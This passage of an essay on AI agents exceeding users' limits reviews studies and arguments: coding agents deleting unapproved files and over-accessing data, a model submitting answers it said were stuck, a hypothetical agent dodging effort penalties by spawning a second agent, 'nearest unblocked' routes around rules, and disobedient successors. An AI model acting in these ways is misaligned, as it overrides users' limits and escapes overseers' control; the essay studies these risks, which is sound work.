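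Current agents are poor at noticing such limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies harmless tasks in which an agent takes a step that makes sense for its goal but that the user never approved. In one example, three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file. *OverAct* (2026) finds that agents access more information than they need, especially when requests are vague. Making them review their plans and remove whatever they didn't need helped much more than only asking them to justify each item.

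Asking the user seems to help. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the agent program, the effort setting and the kind of task. Asking may not be the cause, though, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to see. The models differed in how often they asked, from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

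#### Training agents to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several pieces of information that an agent needed for programming and database tasks. The agent could recover them by asking a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, solved 90.7% of them within three attempts with all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 solved 17.3% and asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps. In 45% of one group of its failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

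These models are no longer the newest. Trinh and colleagues also tested a remedy by training a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At those rates, a question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. The model was also rewarded for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and vice versa, so the training probably taught something general about when to ask.

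In these tasks, however, an agent that doesn't ask almost always fails, whereas the agent in the copying example can complete the table without asking. Training that rewards only completed tasks would give it no reason to ask. Developers would have to include tasks where the agent can succeed by a route the user would have forbidden, and reward it for checking first.

They would also have to limit the number of questions. Suppose a question costs the user 50 cents of time, and a route that the user would have forbidden does $500 of damage. Asking is worthwhile if more than one in a thousand of the routes the agent asks about are that bad. If the agent asks about every small step, far fewer will be, and users will probably start approving everything without reading it. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way for coding agents to choose their questions without extra training, by checking which answers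 would change how the program behaves. Agents could apply a similar test to routes and ask only if the answer might change what they do.

Asking also works only if somebody is there to answer, and the agents at Hugging Face may have had nobody to ask. Even when somebody answers, the harm may fall on someone else. The resident would have approved all 600 requests to the council, so her agent would need a separate reason to consider the records officers.

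### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

Some people have proposed making AI systems lazy in general. *Laziness in AI* suggests severe penalties for hard work, especially immediate hard work. For example, half of everything the AI values could depend on not working above a certain level in the next hour. It would secure 50% of the total after one such hour, 75% after two, and 87.5% after three.

The post presents this as a rough and possibly "insanely bad" idea. It is flawed because, if the value of finishing a task stays the same, the AI only has to wait. By the tenth hour, working hard would risk less than 0.1% of the total, and the AI could do all the work it had put off.

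In If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that laziness wouldn't last in a very capable system. They accept that developers could train a language model to talk and act like a lazy person, and could even, at great expense, penalise it for trying too hard or for persisting with problems that take too much effort. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be "something like a surface patch". They think the laziness would wear off as developers pushed the system to do harder things, such as curing cancer, or as it reflected on itself and changed itself.

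Yudkowsky and Soares think so because relentless pursuit of a goal seems to them a simpler structure for a mind than limited pursuit. A lazy system has to push towards its goal a little, but not too much, and must also avoid building anything that would push harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but don't support it with an experiment. Their prediction is about superintelligence, so laziness could still be useful in weaker agents.

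Their other argument applies to today's agents as well. A lazy system may find that the easiest way to finish a job is to build a harder-working system to do it. Suppose a developer triples the agent's effort costs in the copying example. Copying then scores 415, so the agent would rather ask. But it could spend $1 on starting a second agent, which copies the site for $20 that the first agent doesn't have to count. The first agent's score is then

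500 − 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = 472

The figure for doing the job itself is higher than the 420 for asking, so the agent delegates it. The developer could fix this by counting the effort of everything the agent sets in motion, but would have to trace that effort through every program and service the agent used.

According to MIRI, a quantilizer might not delegate like this if handing a decision to a maximiser would be bizarre among the human actions it chooses from. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but many people now delegate their work to AI agents every day, so delegation has become ordinary.

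#### Refusing instead of resting

To be safe, an AI may not need to be lazy or to resemble people in other ways. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) argues against the view in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that AI systems with strange, inhuman motives would almost certainly be disastrous. An AI would need exactly the right values if it were going to reshape the whole world according to them, but an AI that follows instructions mainly needs to reject harmful options, and it can do that for reasons no person would have.

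Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that calls for the same behaviour in nearly every real situation. The second AI may be just as safe as the first. He compares it to a program that recognises cats in an odd way. The program may be right about almost every photograph, although the picture it rates most catlike might look nothing like a cat. Rejecting bad actions is more like sorting photographs than searching for the most catlike one.

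If this is right, it matters less that agents lack people's dislike of work. An agent that stops after a refusal is safe in the copying example, even if the copying takes it no effort and its concept of a refusal is unusual.

Rules for people are easier to write, though, because people dislike work. Carlsmith discusses the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that is forbidden one harmful route finds a similar one that its rules don't cover. Blocking the two or three easiest routes often stops a person, because the rest are too much trouble, but an agent that doesn't mind the trouble may have hundreds left.

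It is also hard to decide how much a rule should count. Counting a refusal as a loss of $460 would stop the agent in the copying example, but not if the table were worth $5,000. Carlsmith advises against solving this with absolute prohibitions, because an AI that could never risk breaking a rule might become obsessed with avoiding even tiny chances of breaking one. But he hopes that rules can work as filters, which remove bad options before the AI compares the rest. The two ideas are compatible if the filter allows a small risk. An agent could drop any route that would probably defy a refusal, however valuable the result, and keep routes that have only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

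Carlsmith treats building a disobedient successor as one more option that a safe AI would have to reject. If developers can teach an AI not to resist being switched off, he thinks they can plausibly teach it not to build such a successor either. This answers the problem of the hard-working servant better than laziness does, because laziness gives an AI a reason to build such a servant. But it depends on the AI's refusals holding in situations unlike its training, which Carlsmith admits could be very hard to ensure. He is more optimistic about systems of intermediate ability than about superintelligence, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people.

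### The demand for persistence

Companies have little reason to make their agents lazy. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that they won't train AIs to give up on laborious problems, because doing so would reduce profits. Developers do penalise long answers, but mainly to save money on computation. OpenAI deliberately trained persistence into the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Carlsmith expects strong demand for AIs that pursue results tenaciously over months or years, but he notes that customers also want them to follow instructions, including instructions about what not to do.

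Of the four remedies, having the agent ask questions fits these incentives best. The model that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask completed more tasks than before, whereas a quantilizer or an agent with a tripled penalty for effort does less useful work. But customers also pay for agents that can work through the night, and an agent that asks a question overnight may have to wait until morning for the answer.
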